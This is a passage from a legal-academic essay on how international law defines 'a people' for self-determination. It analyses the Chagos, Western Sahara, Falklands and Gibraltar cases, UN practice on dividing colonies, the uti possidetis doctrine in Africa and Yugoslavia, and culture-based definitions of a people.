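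The Chagossians' supporters also accuse Britain of a double standard. Britain promises to protect the self-determination of all its overseas territories, including Pitcairn in the Pacific, which has fewer than 50 residents. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Baroness Meyer compared the Chagossians with the Falkland Islanders and Gibraltarians when she backed an amendment to give the Chagossians a say before the transfer (Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate* (2026)).

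The British government answered in a 2025 memorandum, which Rule and colleagues quote, that the islands "have, and had, no settled population", so no question of self-determination arises. The claim about the past is false. Britain's commissioner for the territory conceded in court in March 2026 that a settled population had lived there by the 1960s. The chief justice who heard the case found that officials had avoided recognising permanent residents because recognition might create obligations under the UN Charter and Resolution 1514.

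Supporters of Mauritius have a better answer. allAfrica's *L'autodétermination au coeur des débats devant la Cour d'appel* (2026) attributes to jurists who favour their interpretation the argument that the islands were not a separate colony until Britain made them one, and that recognising a separate Chagossian right to self-determination now would repeat the dismemberment of 1965. They argue that the Chagossians' rights should be protected within Mauritius. They add that Britain held no vote on the islands in over fifty years, and that the governments that expelled the Chagossians never invoked self-determination.

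The point about the expelling governments is weaker than it looks. If the chief justice is right about the internal documents, British officials kept quiet about self-determination because they worried that the islanders might be entitled to it. The argument about 1965 is much stronger. If the inhabitants of any unlawfully detached territory automatically became its people, an administering power could create a new people by breaking the law. But this shows only that the Chagossians cannot veto the return of the islands to Mauritius, not that Mauritius and Britain may settle the islands' future without consulting them.

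CERD, the UN committee on racial discrimination, seems to take an intermediate position. Rule and colleagues quote two texts in which it referred to the Chagossians' own right to self-determination. In June 2025 it asked Mauritius to let them take part in the negotiations "in fulfilment of" that right, and in December it complained that the British treaty with Mauritius restricted their exercise of the right. The committee's decisions are not binding, and in the passages quoted it asked for consultation and a right of return, not for a Chagossian vote on sovereignty. Its position is compatible with the Court's opinion if it meant an internal right, held by the Chagossians as a people within the Mauritian people, though that would fit awkwardly with a strict territorial definition.

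#### The 2025 treaty and the court cases

Britain agreed to give up the islands in a treaty it signed with Mauritius on 22 May 2025. Mauritius would gain sovereignty over the whole archipelago and lease Diego Garcia back to Britain for at least 99 years at £120 million or more a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). The treaty would let people settle on the outer islands, but Chagossians could not return to live on Diego Garcia.

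As of late November 2026, the treaty was not in force. President Trump turned against it in January, after his administration had welcomed it the year before, and the British bill needed to ratify it ran out of time in May. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over the use of Diego Garcia against Iran. Britain's defence secretary said in September that the agreement could not go ahead without American support. At the Commonwealth summit in early November, the two prime ministers agreed to draw up a joint plan by the end of the year (allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026)). Mauritius has since said that it may otherwise seek other remedies under international law (Le Mauricien's *La bombe de Diego Garcia à désamorcer aux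 Chagos !*).

The Chagossians have had little success in court. Four of them landed on the Peros Banhos atoll in February 2026, intending to stay. On 31 March the Supreme Court of the British Indian Ocean Territory, as Britain calls the islands, quashed a rule that no one had a right of abode there. Cormacain (2026), in *Mandarin*, welcomed the judgment and called the order containing the rule a colonial anachronism. But on 12 November the territory's Court of Appeal found for the British commissioner on all grounds, and the claimants plan to go to the Privy Council in London (Le Mauricien's *Chagos Deal : À l’heure du Final Countdown !*).

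In a separate case against the treaty, the High Court in England held that ministers had no duty to consult the Chagossians. Solicitors Journal's *Pompe and Mandarin v Secretary of State* lists the six grounds of challenge, which include discrimination and unfair procedure but not self-determination. The court saw the claims as an attack on the government's power to make treaties, which English judges rarely review.

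### Western Sahara: the people and the inhabitants

The dispute in Western Sahara is about which individuals belong to the territory's people, because many of the original inhabitants have left and many others have moved in.

Spain still ruled Western Sahara when Morocco and Mauritania claimed it in the 1970s. In its advisory opinion of 16 October 1975, the International Court of Justice found that some of the nomadic tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, but that neither country had ties of sovereignty over the land that could override self-determination. The territory's future depended on the will of "the peoples of the Territory". Despite the plural, the Court did not suggest that each tribe could decide separately.

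The Court also mentioned that the General Assembly had sometimes not consulted the inhabitants of a colony. It said that in some of these cases the reason was that a population "did not constitute a 'people' entitled to self-determination". So even in the Court's view, the inhabitants of a colony are not always a people, but the opinion gives no examples of the exceptions and no criteria for identifying them.

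Spain withdrew by early 1976. Morocco took over most of the territory, thousands of Sahrawis (the original inhabitants) fled to camps in Algeria, and Moroccan settlers arrived. In 1991 the UN began to organise a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. To list the voters, it started from a 1974 Spanish census, which had counted about 74,000 people, and added others with family ties to the territory or membership of its tribes. Tribal leaders gave evidence about who belonged. By 2000 UN officials had examined about 198,000 applicants and provisionally accepted about 86,000, but appeals from rejected applicants blocked the process and the referendum never took place.

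The UN set out to identify the people of a territory, but ended up asking about descent and tribe. A purely residential test would have been easier to apply, but would have excluded the refugees and let the settlers help decide. In 2003 the UN envoy James Baker proposed a compromise that also gave a vote to everyone who had lived in the territory since the end of 1999. Morocco rejected that plan too, because it still allowed a vote for independence.

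The EU's Court of Justice had to choose between the two groups on 4 October 2024, when it ruled on trade and fisheries agreements between the EU and Morocco. The agreements applied to Western Sahara, and the EU institutions had consulted people and organisations there. The judges distinguished a territory's population, meaning its inhabitants, from its people, the political unit with the right to self-determination. They found that most of the present inhabitants did not belong to the people of Western Sahara and that most of that people lived elsewhere, so consulting the inhabitants did not amount to obtaining the people's consent. But they allowed the EU to presume consent to a future agreement that imposed no obligations on the Sahrawis and gave them a verifiable benefit from their own resources.

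I think the distinction is the right one for a territory under occupation.

Otherwise a state could change who the people are by expelling one population and moving in another. It also weakens the British argument about Chagos, because a population does not lose its rights when the ruling power removes it. It does not rebut the Mauritian argument, because, unlike the Chagos islands, Western Sahara was always a separate colony.

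The Security Council has since moved closer to Morocco's position. On 31 October 2025 it adopted Resolution 2797 by 11 votes to none, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining and Algeria not voting. The resolution makes Morocco's 2007 autonomy plan the basis for negotiations and describes genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as potentially the most feasible outcome. It still calls for a solution that provides for the self-determination of "the people of Western Sahara". The Moroccan plan would put the autonomy statute to a referendum of "the populations concerned". If this means everyone who lives there now, most voters would be residents whom the EU's judges did not count as part of the people of Western Sahara.

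### The Falkland Islands and Gibraltar

The Falklands and Gibraltar have been on the UN list since 1946, and their residents have voted almost unanimously to stay British. Gibraltar's voters chose British over Spanish sovereignty by 12,138 to 44 in September 1967, and rejected sharing sovereignty with Spain by 17,900 to 187 in 2002. In March 2013, Falkland Islanders voted 1,513 to 3 to remain a British overseas territory.

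Spain and Argentina say that these votes do not matter, because the residents are not a people with a right to self-determination. Spain ceded Gibraltar to Britain in 1713, after British and Dutch forces had captured it and most of the Spanish inhabitants had left. Argentina says that Britain expelled its authorities from the Falklands in 1833 and then brought in a British population. Both governments conclude that British rule divides their countries, contrary to paragraph 6, and that the territory must be returned. Argentina's constitution commits the country to respecting the islanders' "way of life", but not to consulting them about the return.

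The General Assembly has largely supported the two claimants, Spain and Argentina. In Resolution 2353 of December 1967, adopted by 73 votes to 19 with 27 abstentions, it cited paragraph 6 of Resolution 1514 and declared that Gibraltar's referendum contravened an earlier resolution. In Resolution 2065 of 1965, it asked Britain and Argentina to negotiate over the Falklands with the "interests" of the population in mind. That resolution did not mention the islanders' wishes or self-determination, and in 1985 the Assembly rejected British amendments that would have added self-determination to that year's resolution on the islands.

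The objection to settlers resembles the EU judges' reasoning about Western Sahara, but the Sahrawis are a displaced people who still claim their territory and would lose their vote to the newcomers, whereas the rival claimants to the Falklands and Gibraltar are states. If settler origins alone disqualified a population, much of Argentina's would be disqualified too, and many Falkland families have been on the islands since the nineteenth century. On the plain territorial definition, the residents of the Falklands and of Gibraltar are peoples. The Assembly reached the opposite result by treating each territory as part of a larger country, which assumes the answer to the sovereignty dispute.

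Gibraltar and the Falklands are also a serious problem for the constitutive approach. Both have been on the list for decades, yet the Assembly has not accepted that their inhabitants may decide their future. Algeria had already shown that the Assembly could recognise a colonial people without listing its territory.

### The divisions that the UN accepted

The UN did let several colonies divide. Most were trust territories (former mandates or enemy colonies that a state administered under UN supervision). The General Assembly wanted one of them, Belgian-administered Ruanda-Urundi, to become a single state, but the elected governments of its two halves refused to unite. In June 1962 the Assembly accepted separate independence for Rwanda and Burundi (Resolution 1746). The division followed the borders of two old kingdoms rather than ethnic lines. Hutu, Tutsi and Twa lived in both kingdoms, whose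 main languages are closely related.

In the British Cameroons, the Assembly arranged separate votes in the north and south in February 1961 on whether to join Nigeria or the Republic of Cameroon. The north chose Nigeria by 146,296 votes to 97,659, and the south chose Cameroon by 233,571 to 97,741. If the UN had counted the votes together, as it did in the Comoros, Cameroon would have won with about 58% and the north would have joined it too. Cameroon protested, but the Assembly endorsed both results by 64 votes to 23, with 10 abstentions (Resolution 1608).

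Five years earlier, the UN had done the opposite in British Togoland. In the 1956 plebiscite, 58% of voters wanted to join the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent as Ghana. Most voters in the south, many of them Ewe with relatives in neighbouring French Togoland, preferred to stay separate. The Assembly still approved the union of the whole territory with the Gold Coast.

The Gilbert and Ellice Islands were an ordinary British colony in the Pacific. The Ellice Islanders were Polynesian and much less numerous than the Micronesian Gilbertese. In 1974 they voted to separate by 3,799 to 293, with a UN mission observing, although Britain had told them they would get no share of the colony's phosphate revenue. The Gilbertese did not vote. The Ellice Islands became independent as Tuvalu in 1978 and the Gilberts as Kiribati in 1979. Of all these cases, this one fits the ethnocultural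 definition best.

The last case is the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which the United States administered. It broke into four parts. Three became states in free association with the United States, and the fourth, the Northern Mariana Islands, voted in 1975 to become an American commonwealth. The Security Council, which was responsible for the territory because of its strategic status, accepted the Northern Marianas arrangement in 1990.

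| Territory | Position of the rest of the territory | Did the administering power keep a part? | UN response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comoros | Opposed losing Mayotte | Yes | Rejected the division |
| Mauritius | Ministers agreed under colonial rule; Mauritius later objected | Yes | Rejected the division |
| British Togoland | Most northern voters wanted union with the Gold Coast | No | Kept the territory whole |
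| Ruanda-Urundi | Both governments wanted separation | No | Accepted two states |
| British Cameroons | Each part voted on its own future | No | Accepted the division |
| Gilbert and Ellice Islands | The Gilbertese did not resist | No | Accepted the division |
| Pacific Islands | The other parts also went their own way | Yes, the Northern Marianas | Accepted the division |

One possible rule is that a colony may divide along existing administrative lines. Britain had run the two parts of the Cameroons separately, and Rwanda and Burundi had kept their own kings under Belgian rule. But the Gilbert and Ellice Islands split despite having a single administration, while British Togoland joined Ghana as one unit even though it had distinct northern and southern sections.

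Another possibility is that the UN objects only when the administering power keeps part of the territory for itself. This explains the hostility to France and Britain over Mayotte and Chagos, and it was probably what most members of the Assembly cared about. It does not explain why the UN let the United States keep the Northern Marianas, though the United States had a veto in the body that decided. It also does not explain British Togoland, where the southern voters were not asking to remain British for good.

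UN practice best fits the rule that a colony stays whole unless its parts are willing to separate. This rule is close to the International Court's requirement of free and genuine consent by the people of the whole territory, but the UN often accepted separate votes or the absence of resistance. The British Cameroons fit the rule least well, because no one asked the two parts whether they agreed to separate from each other. The rule does not cover Gibraltar or the Falklands, where the question is whether an outside state owns the entire territory.

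The constitutive approach is consistent with every row of the table, because under it whatever the UN approves becomes law. But it would have been equally consistent with the opposite decisions, so the people of Mayotte could not have used it in 1974 to work out whether their votes would count separately. They could have used the consent rule, and the answer would have depended on the other three islands. The Ellice Islanders were able to leave largely because the Gilbertese let them. In the invented colony, the northerners could join their kin across the border only if the people of the coast and the hills agreed, however distinct the northerners' language and customs were.

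## Uti possidetis: how administrative borders became the borders of peoples

Under the rule of uti possidetis, when a colony becomes independent, the administrative borders it has at that moment usually become the borders of the new state. Lawyers call the moment that fixes the borders the critical date. If one empire had ruled both the invented colony and the country next door, a governor might have been able to move the line between the northerners and their kin by decree. At independence that line would become an international border, and moving it would require an agreement between two states.

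Uti possidetis is a rule about land, but it strongly influences who counts as a people. Under the territorial definition, whoever draws a territory's border also decides who belongs to its people.

### From Roman law to Spanish America

The name *uti possidetis* comes from a Roman court order. When two people disputed a piece of land, a magistrate called the praetor forbade them to disturb the current occupant by force. Occupants lost this protection if they had taken the land from the other party by force or stealth, or held it only by that party's permission. The order settled who kept the land for the time being, and the loser could still sue for ownership. *Drawing a Better Line* (Ratner 1996) traces the international rule back to this order. In international law the phrase no longer meant a provisional arrangement, and European states used it to justify keeping the land they held.

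The Spanish American republics turned uti possidetis into a rule about colonial borders in the early nineteenth century. *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, written for a 2013 case between Burkina Faso and Niger, identifies two purposes. The republics wanted to leave no land open to claims by other empires, so they treated even remote regions as belonging to whichever republic had succeeded the Spanish province there. They also needed borders with one another, and adopted the old provincial limits as those borders. The borders depended on the legal title in Spanish royal orders, even where nobody had enforced it, which is why lawyers often add the word "juris" (of law) to the name. The indigenous peoples who lived in many of these regions had no say in these decisions.

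The rule was less clear in practice than in theory. Spanish records were often vague, and Brazil, a former Portuguese colony, preferred a version based on actual possession. Ratner notes that in a 1933 arbitration Honduras argued for legal title and Guatemala for possession. Peru and Ecuador were still fighting over their border in 1995.

### The Cairo resolution

African leaders did not at first want to keep the colonial borders. In December 1958, the All-African People's Conference in Accra denounced "artificial frontiers" that divided people of the same stock and called for them to be abolished or adjusted soon. This was close to an ethnocultural argument, although the delegates mainly hoped that African unity would make borders less important.

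The Organisation of African Unity (OAU) took the opposite course at its first summit, in Cairo in July 1964, where the heads of state pledged to respect "the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". According to Yusuf, only Somalia and Morocco voted against the resolution, and both had claims on their neighbours' land. Somalia claimed the Ogaden in Ethiopia and the north of Kenya, where many Somalis lived. Their position resembled that of the northerners in the invented colony, and under the OAU's resolution they were to remain within Ethiopia and Kenya.

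Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, played a leading part in founding the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) in 1963. Andrew Small, in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, argues that this helped settle which unit in Africa was entitled to self-determination, because the OAU later endorsed the colonial borders. Small calls this an unintended legacy, which seems right, since Nkrumah wanted to unite the continent.

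African states have mostly kept the pledge. Foucher (2019) describes Eritrea and South Sudan as rare exceptions, though Eritrea is only partly an exception because it left Ethiopia along an Italian colonial border. South Sudan seceded under strong outside pressure, and according to Foucher only a referendum persuaded the African Union, the OAU's successor, to accept the secession.

### Burkina Faso and Mali

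The leading judicial account of the rule is the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986), which concerned a strip of land between Burkina Faso and Mali. The two countries agreed in 1983 to submit the dispute to a chamber of five judges, and fought a short war over the strip in December 1985 while the case was pending. They had already agreed that the settlement should respect the frontiers inherited from colonisation. The Chamber acknowledged that it therefore did not need to prove that any general rule required this, but it still described such a rule at length.

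In paragraph 20, the Chamber called uti possidetis a general principle connected with gaining independence "wherever it occurs". Its purpose was to prevent "fratricidal struggles" over borders after the colonial power withdrew. In the next four paragraphs, the Chamber argued that African states had applied an existing rule rather than created a new one, so the Cairo resolution confirmed existing law. The rule could therefore apply to both countries, even though they had become independent in 1960, four years before the resolution and three years before the OAU was founded.

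The most important difficulty for defining a people appears in paragraph 25, where the Chamber acknowledged that, at first sight, uti possidetis "conflicts outright" with the right of peoples to self-determination. It resolved this by reasoning that African states needed stability to survive and develop, and had therefore consented to respect the colonial borders and to take them into account when interpreting self-determination. In paragraph 26 it added that they had chosen the rule deliberately.

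The Chamber's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If a general rule already bound every new state in 1960, the conflict with self-determination existed before anyone consented in Cairo. If consent resolves the conflict, the solution may not extend to countries that refused, such as Somalia, or to other continents. States also gave that consent, although the right to self-determination belongs to peoples. A government can speak for a people if the people is everyone in its territory, but this assumes the territorial definition that the argument would have to justify.

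Under uti possidetis, a new state receives its territory as it stands at independence. The International Court of Justice compared this to a "photograph" (paragraph 30). The rule "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands", so a court does not ask whether the colonial power drew the line fairly or should have drawn it elsewhere. French colonial law mattered only as evidence of where the line ran.

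The parties disagreed slightly about the critical date. Burkina Faso relied on the dates in June and August 1960 when the two countries became independent, and Mali on early 1959, when the French authorities last took part in setting the administrative divisions. Both accepted that the border had not changed between those dates. The Chamber drew a line dividing the strip between the two countries.

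The judgment is still the usual starting point for courts and scholars. In *Freezing colonial borders* (August 2026), Tamburini argues that it made uti possidetis a founding doctrine of postcolonial statehood. The Chamber presented itself as applying an old rule, but Tamburini's description of its influence is probably more accurate, since later judges quoted its general statements in disputes where the parties had not agreed on the rule beforehand. Tamburini also warns that legal certainty has coexisted with persistent tension in border regions where populations are highly mobile and governments are weak.

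### What a critical date in 1940 would have produced

The Chamber's short history of Upper Volta, as Burkina Faso was called until 1984, shows how much depended on the date at which the borders were fixed. In 1918, the land of both countries belonged to a single French colony, Upper Senegal and Niger. A presidential decree of 1 March 1919 made several of its districts into the new colony of Upper Volta. Another decree abolished Upper Volta on 5 September 1932 and divided its districts among Niger, French Sudan (now Mali) and the Ivory Coast. A French law restored it on 4 September 1947 with the borders it had when it was abolished.

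Ouagadougou is now the capital of Burkina Faso, Dori is a town in its north-east, and Bamako is the capital of Mali. The table shows which colony each belonged to at four possible critical dates.

| Critical date | Ouagadougou | Dori | Bamako |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1918 | Upper Senegal and Niger | Upper Senegal and Niger | Upper Senegal and Niger |
| 1925 | Upper Volta | Upper Volta | French Sudan |
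| 1940 | Ivory Coast | Niger | French Sudan |
| 1960 | Upper Volta | Upper Volta | French Sudan, by then part of independent Mali |

If the colonies had become independent in 1940, Upper Volta would not have become a state under uti possidetis, because it was not then a separate colony. Under the territorial definition, the inhabitants of Ouagadougou would have belonged to the people of the Ivory Coast, and those of Dori to the people of Niger. Had independence come in 1918, both groups would have belonged to the same people as the inhabitants of Bamako. The people they belonged to would have changed with the colonial borders, without anyone moving, learning a new language or changing their mind about whom they wanted to live with.

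Under the ethnocultural definition, the Mossi, the largest group in Upper Volta, remained one people while they were divided between colonies from 1932 to 1947. Their most senior ruler, the Mogho Naba, campaigned to have Upper Volta restored. France agreed partly because it wanted to weaken a nationalist party based in the Ivory Coast. The 1947 law restoring the colony was therefore partly a response to the wishes of an existing people, although the colony also contained Fulani, Lobi, Bobo and many others who had not been part of the Mossi kingdoms.

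A defender of the rule could reply that most countries' borders were once imposed, and that people can become one people by living under the same institutions. By 1960 the inhabitants of Upper Volta had lived together in the restored territory for thirteen years and had voted in elections there. This shared history is a reasonable argument for treating them as a people, but uti possidetis does not depend on it. The rule would have produced the same borders if France had restored the colony only days before independence.

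### The Yugoslav republics

In 1991 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, set up a commission of five judges to advise its peace conference on Yugoslavia, chaired by Robert Badinter, the president of France's Constitutional Council. Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics, and Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence in June. In Opinion 1, of November 1991, the Badinter Commission found that the federation was dissolving. The republics were therefore not seceding from a surviving state whose borders the law protected, and the legal status of their own borders had to be decided.

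In Opinion 3, of January 1992, the Commission held that the internal borders between the republics would become international frontiers unless the republics agreed otherwise. It cited the 1986 judgment for the claim that uti possidetis was a general principle, and quoted its sentence about fratricidal struggles. But it ended the quotation before the words that tied those struggles to "the withdrawal of the administering power". It also relied on the Yugoslav constitution, which barred changes to a republic's territory without that republic's consent.

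Opinion 2, issued on the same day, answered Serbia's question about whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia had the right to self-determination. The Commission replied that, whatever the circumstances, the right "must not involve changes to existing frontiers at the time of independence" unless the states concerned agreed. It held that the Serbs were entitled to the rights of minorities and ethnic groups, including recognition of their identity. It also suggested that the republics could agree to let these Serbs choose their nationality.

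The 1991 census counted about 580,000 Serbs in Croatia, roughly 12% of its population, and about 1.4 million in Bosnia, roughly 31%. In Yugoslavia they had belonged to one of the federation's constituent nations and had lived in the same state as the Serbs of Serbia. When Croatia and Bosnia became independent, an international border separated them from Serbia. Croats could leave Yugoslavia because they had a republic, but Serbs in Croatia could not leave Croatia because their districts had never been a republic.

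The Yugoslav constitution made this harder to justify, because its preamble gave the right to self-determination, including secession, to the country's nations, while the borders belonged to its republics. In 1991 and 1992 the Commission relied on the constitution's protection of the republics' borders and left aside the promise to the nations, which would have been difficult to keep. In much of Bosnia, Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims lived in the same towns, so any division into national territories would have left large numbers of people outside their own nation's territory. Serb forces tried to create a Serb territory by expelling non-Serbs.

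The war in Croatia had begun months before the first of the opinions, so they did not cause it. The war in Bosnia began in April 1992 despite them. David Owen, who later mediated for the European Community, blamed the refusal to negotiate internal borders. In a passage that Ratner quotes, he wrote that this refusal put the peacemakers in a "straitjacket" that inhibited compromise. His account is useful because he took part in the talks, but he could not know whether negotiating borders would have reduced the fighting or spread it to districts that were still quiet.

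The Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended the war, kept Bosnia's outer borders and divided the country internally. Its constitution names Bosniaks (the Bosnian Muslims), Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples", so one territory officially contained several peoples.

### Lines that nobody meant as frontiers

Ratner's main objection to extending the rule to countries like Yugoslavia is that governments draw internal borders for different purposes than international ones. An internal line may decide which office collects taxes or which party committee runs the schools. People on the wrong side of it can still cross it freely and appeal to the same national government. Because the consequences are small, governments draw such lines with less care, and the inhabitants have little reason to contest them until independence, when the consequences grow and it is too late to object.

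Ratner draws good examples from the Soviet Union. Moscow transferred Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one in 1954, and a large area from the Kazakh republic to the Uzbek one in 1963. In 1991 the inhabitants of both areas found themselves in independent states whose borders had mattered little in practice when the authorities drew them. The International Court conceded the general point in a 1992 case between El Salvador and Honduras, which Yusuf quotes, when it described the old Spanish lines as "intended originally for quite other purposes".

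Shaw (1997), in *Peoples, Territorialism and Boundaries*, defends inherited borders by arguing that self-determination was already "territorially defined" when it became a legal right. Self-determination broke the legal link between a colony and its ruler but kept the colony whole, and did not let each group inside choose its own future. On this account, the conflict that troubled the Chamber in 1986 largely disappears, because the people who held the right were the population of the territory from the start. Shaw adds that this was deliberate, since states wanted to preserve stable territorial relationships as far as possible.

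Shaw's description fits the colonies well, since the General Assembly usually treated each colony's population as a single people. It fits Yugoslavia less well, because no UN body had identified the population of each republic as a people before the federation collapsed. The Commission therefore could not simply apply an already accepted definition. Shaw rightly calls the Commission's statement in Opinion 2 influential, but that does not show that it described earlier law correctly.

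The argument from stability is stronger than the argument from definition. When a state collapses, its successors need a border at once, and everyone knows roughly where the existing one is. Otherwise, they must draw a new one by force or negotiate it with parties who may already be fighting. States can still replace the inherited border by agreement, as Opinions 2 and 3 both allowed. The Czechs and Slovaks kept their internal border when they separated peacefully in 1993, and most of the former Soviet republics have kept theirs too.

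But a default affects the negotiations that follow it. Croatia had little reason to bargain over districts that the Commission had said belonged to it. Legal clarity also does not deter a state willing to ignore it, as Russia showed when it seized Crimea in 2014. The rule therefore survives Ratner's objection as an emergency measure, but the objection is a good reason not to treat the resulting border as evidence that the people inside it chose to be grouped together.

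### Whose consent?

The Chamber in 1986 relied on the consent of African states, but Mutua (1995), in *Why Redraw the Map of Africa*, denies that this consent had much to do with African peoples. Mutua argues that the West decolonised the colonial state, not the peoples it had ruled, and that the elites who took over those states exercised the right to self-determination in place of those peoples. In Mutua's view, the post-colonial state inherited no moral legitimacy because the colonial state had none, and this is the basic reason it has failed. Mutua wants to break up the existing states and redraw the map around pre-colonial nations and peoples.

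The facts of Cairo make Mutua's point about elites hard to rebut. The heads of state who accepted the colonial borders there owed their positions to those borders, and most had never asked their voters about them. Nkrumah's Ghana was a partial exception, because British Togoland had joined it after a plebiscite. Independence movements had wide popular support in many colonies, but people could support independence from France or Britain without agreeing to share a state with everyone else in the same colony.

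The claim that Africa's colonial borders were careless inventions is weaker. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2025) relates the partition of Africa to pre-colonial states and geography. *African Borders*, the African Economic History Network's summary of such research, concludes that many colonial states were artificial but that the borders between them generally were not. Even some straight lines in the Sahara reflect the homelands of different Tuareg groups. These findings do not show that the people inside a border were one people, because a border can follow the edge of an old kingdom and still enclose several others.

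Redrawing the map would also require somebody to list the pre-colonial peoples. Many African kingdoms ruled several groups, and their borders shifted. In sixty years of independence, people have also moved, intermarried and formed new loyalties. Belgium's proposal was impractical in the 1950s because nobody at the UN could say what a people was, and Mutua's would face the same difficulty. Researchers can measure how often inherited borders have led to war, but neither presidents' consent to those borders nor later stability can show that the original units were peoples.

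### A separate African rule

In the 2013 case between Burkina Faso and Niger, Yusuf agreed with the Court's decision but objected to its habit of treating the Cairo resolution as an African version of uti possidetis. No official OAU or African Union document on borders mentions uti possidetis. Yusuf cites an estimate that only about a quarter of African borders had been lines within one empire. Most came from treaties between colonial powers, which a court can apply without relying on uti possidetis.

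Yusuf also distinguishes the two rules by what they do. Uti possidetis gives a method for finding a border, by looking up the colonial power's own law and preferring legal title to actual possession. The Cairo resolution obliges African states to respect one another's territory, but gives no method for finding a border. It puts the borders in a "holding pattern" until the countries concerned settle their differences peacefully or the continent becomes more united. The borders are inviolable in that nobody may change them by force, but states can change them by agreement.

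Yusuf's reading of the 1964 text is more convincing than the Chamber's. The resolution has two operative paragraphs, and nothing in it endorses colonial law as a source of title. Yusuf also doubts that governments hostile to colonialism meant to ratify their former rulers' administrative law. The difference between the two readings had little effect on the outcome in 1986, because Burkina Faso and Mali had agreed to use the inherited frontiers. It matters more for the Badinter Commission, which relied on the Chamber's claim that African practice had confirmed a worldwide principle. If Yusuf is right, African practice provides little evidence for that principle.

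Separating the two rules does not necessarily help ethnic groups that want to leave. *Boundaries and Secession in Africa and International Law* also denies that uti possidetis is a general principle of law, but argues that African practice produced its own customary rules. Some of these prohibit secession and the redrawing of boundaries, and African states may not override them. The book proposes an exception for groups under domination in multi-ethnic states. Yusuf's version would at least allow Ethiopia and Somalia to agree on a different border, though the Somalis of the Ogaden would have no right to insist on one.

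### Fixing a border and defining a people

A rule about borders settles which state governs a piece of land, but it takes a definition of a people to settle who has the right to decide the land's political status. A state can keep its borders and still recognise several peoples within them, as Bosnia's constitution does, and one people can be recognised on both sides of a border. States can also move a border by agreement without anyone concluding that this has created a new people.

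In Opinion 2, the Badinter Commission conflated the question of whether borders may change with the question of whether a group is a people. Serbia had asked whether a group held the right to self-determination, which depends on whether that group is a people. The Commission answered that borders must not change, and then listed the group's rights as a minority. Even if borders must not change, it does not follow that the group is only a minority. The Serbs of Croatia could have been a people, or part of one, with a right to internal self-determination that left the frontier intact, and the Commission never explained why they were not.

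Uti possidetis also does not determine which administrative units become states. French West Africa, under a governor-general, was divided into colonies, which were divided into districts, subdivisions and cantons. All of these had borders on the day of independence. The colonies became states because France and African politicians had made them the units of self-government, not because uti possidetis required it. French Sudan became independent on 20 June 1960 in a federation with Senegal, and Senegal left two months later. On the June date, Dakar and Bamako were in the same new state, but the Chamber used the borders of French Sudan without asking whether the federation's population had been a people.

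In Yugoslavia the Commission likewise applied the rule to the republics but not to the provinces inside Serbia, although Kosovo had its own borders and institutions.

Uti possidetis therefore applies only after somebody has decided which population may become a state. Yusuf's account of Africa confirms this order. The OAU promised to respect the borders of the states that emerged from self-determination, including states that had divided or merged beforehand. The UN counted the votes of the British Cameroons in two parts and those of British Togoland as a whole, and the new borders followed from those decisions. If the UN had counted the votes differently, uti possidetis would have protected different borders.

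In the invented colony, uti possidetis explains why the northerners' villages belong to the new state on the day after independence. The earlier decision to count their votes together with those of the coast and the hills needs a separate justification.

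## Defining a people by shared culture

The main alternative to counting the coast, the hills and the north as one people is to treat each as a people because of its culture. This requires deciding what the members must share, how much they must share, and whether they must also want to be a people. International bodies have described such groups several times but have not produced a binding definition. They have mostly left it to philosophers to explain why a shared culture should give anyone a claim to political power.

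### Three descriptions

The best-known description is in UNESCO's *Final Report and Recommendations* (1990), which came out of a meeting of experts in Paris in November 1989. It has four parts:

1. The members share some or all of seven features: a historical tradition, a racial or ethnic identity, a homogeneous culture, a language, a religious or ideological affinity, a connection to a territory, and an economic life.
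2. The group can be small, like the population of a micro-state, but a loose association of people inside a state does not qualify.
3. Taken together, the members want to count as a people or are conscious of being one, even if some of them are not.
4. Possibly, the group also has institutions or other means of expressing its common characteristics and its will for identity.

The experts called this a description, not a definition, and presented the features only as some that participants had mentioned. Barten notes that governments have never adopted it in an international document, and that even the organisation's General Conference did not adopt it.

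In a 1981 study, UN special rapporteur Aureliu Cristescu collected what delegates in the General Assembly and other UN bodies had said about the meaning of "a people". Some wanted to limit the term to ethnically or otherwise related people on a homogeneous territory. Others wanted it to cover only large national groups, and would have kept "politically backward peoples" under international trusteeship until they were ready. Cristescu thought it premature and even presumptuous to set a universal definition, but drew three elements from the debates for use in particular cases. A people is a social entity with a clear identity and its own characteristics. It has a relationship with a territory, even if somebody has wrongfully expelled it and put another population in its place. It is distinct from an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority.

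The second element fits the Sahrawi refugees well. The third is less useful because it assumes that we can already tell a people from a minority.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave an older and stricter formula in 1930. A 1919 convention let members of the Greek minority in Bulgaria and the Bulgarian minority in Greece emigrate to the country of their kin and receive the value of what they left behind. This included the churches, schools and other property of their "communities", so the commission handling the claims needed to know what a community was. The Court described it as a group of people who live in a given country or locality, have their own race, religion, language and traditions, and are united by this common identity in "a sentiment of solidarity". They aim to preserve their traditions, maintain their worship,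 bring up their children in the spirit of their race and help one another.

Bulgaria argued that the word "community" meant institutions with legal personality, such as monasteries and hospitals. The Court held that the existence of a community was a question of fact, and that recognition under local law made no difference. This part of the opinion is useful to any group whose government denies that the group exists. But the Court was interpreting a treaty about the property of minorities, so its definition has little authority on who holds the right to self-determination.

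### Shared features and the will to be a people

The three texts set different requirements. The Permanent Court's wording seems to require all four shared traits as well as solidarity. Cristescu's elements require a territory and an identity but do not specify what the identity consists of. The 1990 description does not require any particular shared feature, but it does require the will or consciousness, so a group could share all seven features and still not be a people. Cristescu's elements do not include the will, although the study states elsewhere that whenever a people has become aware of being one, definitions have proved superfluous.

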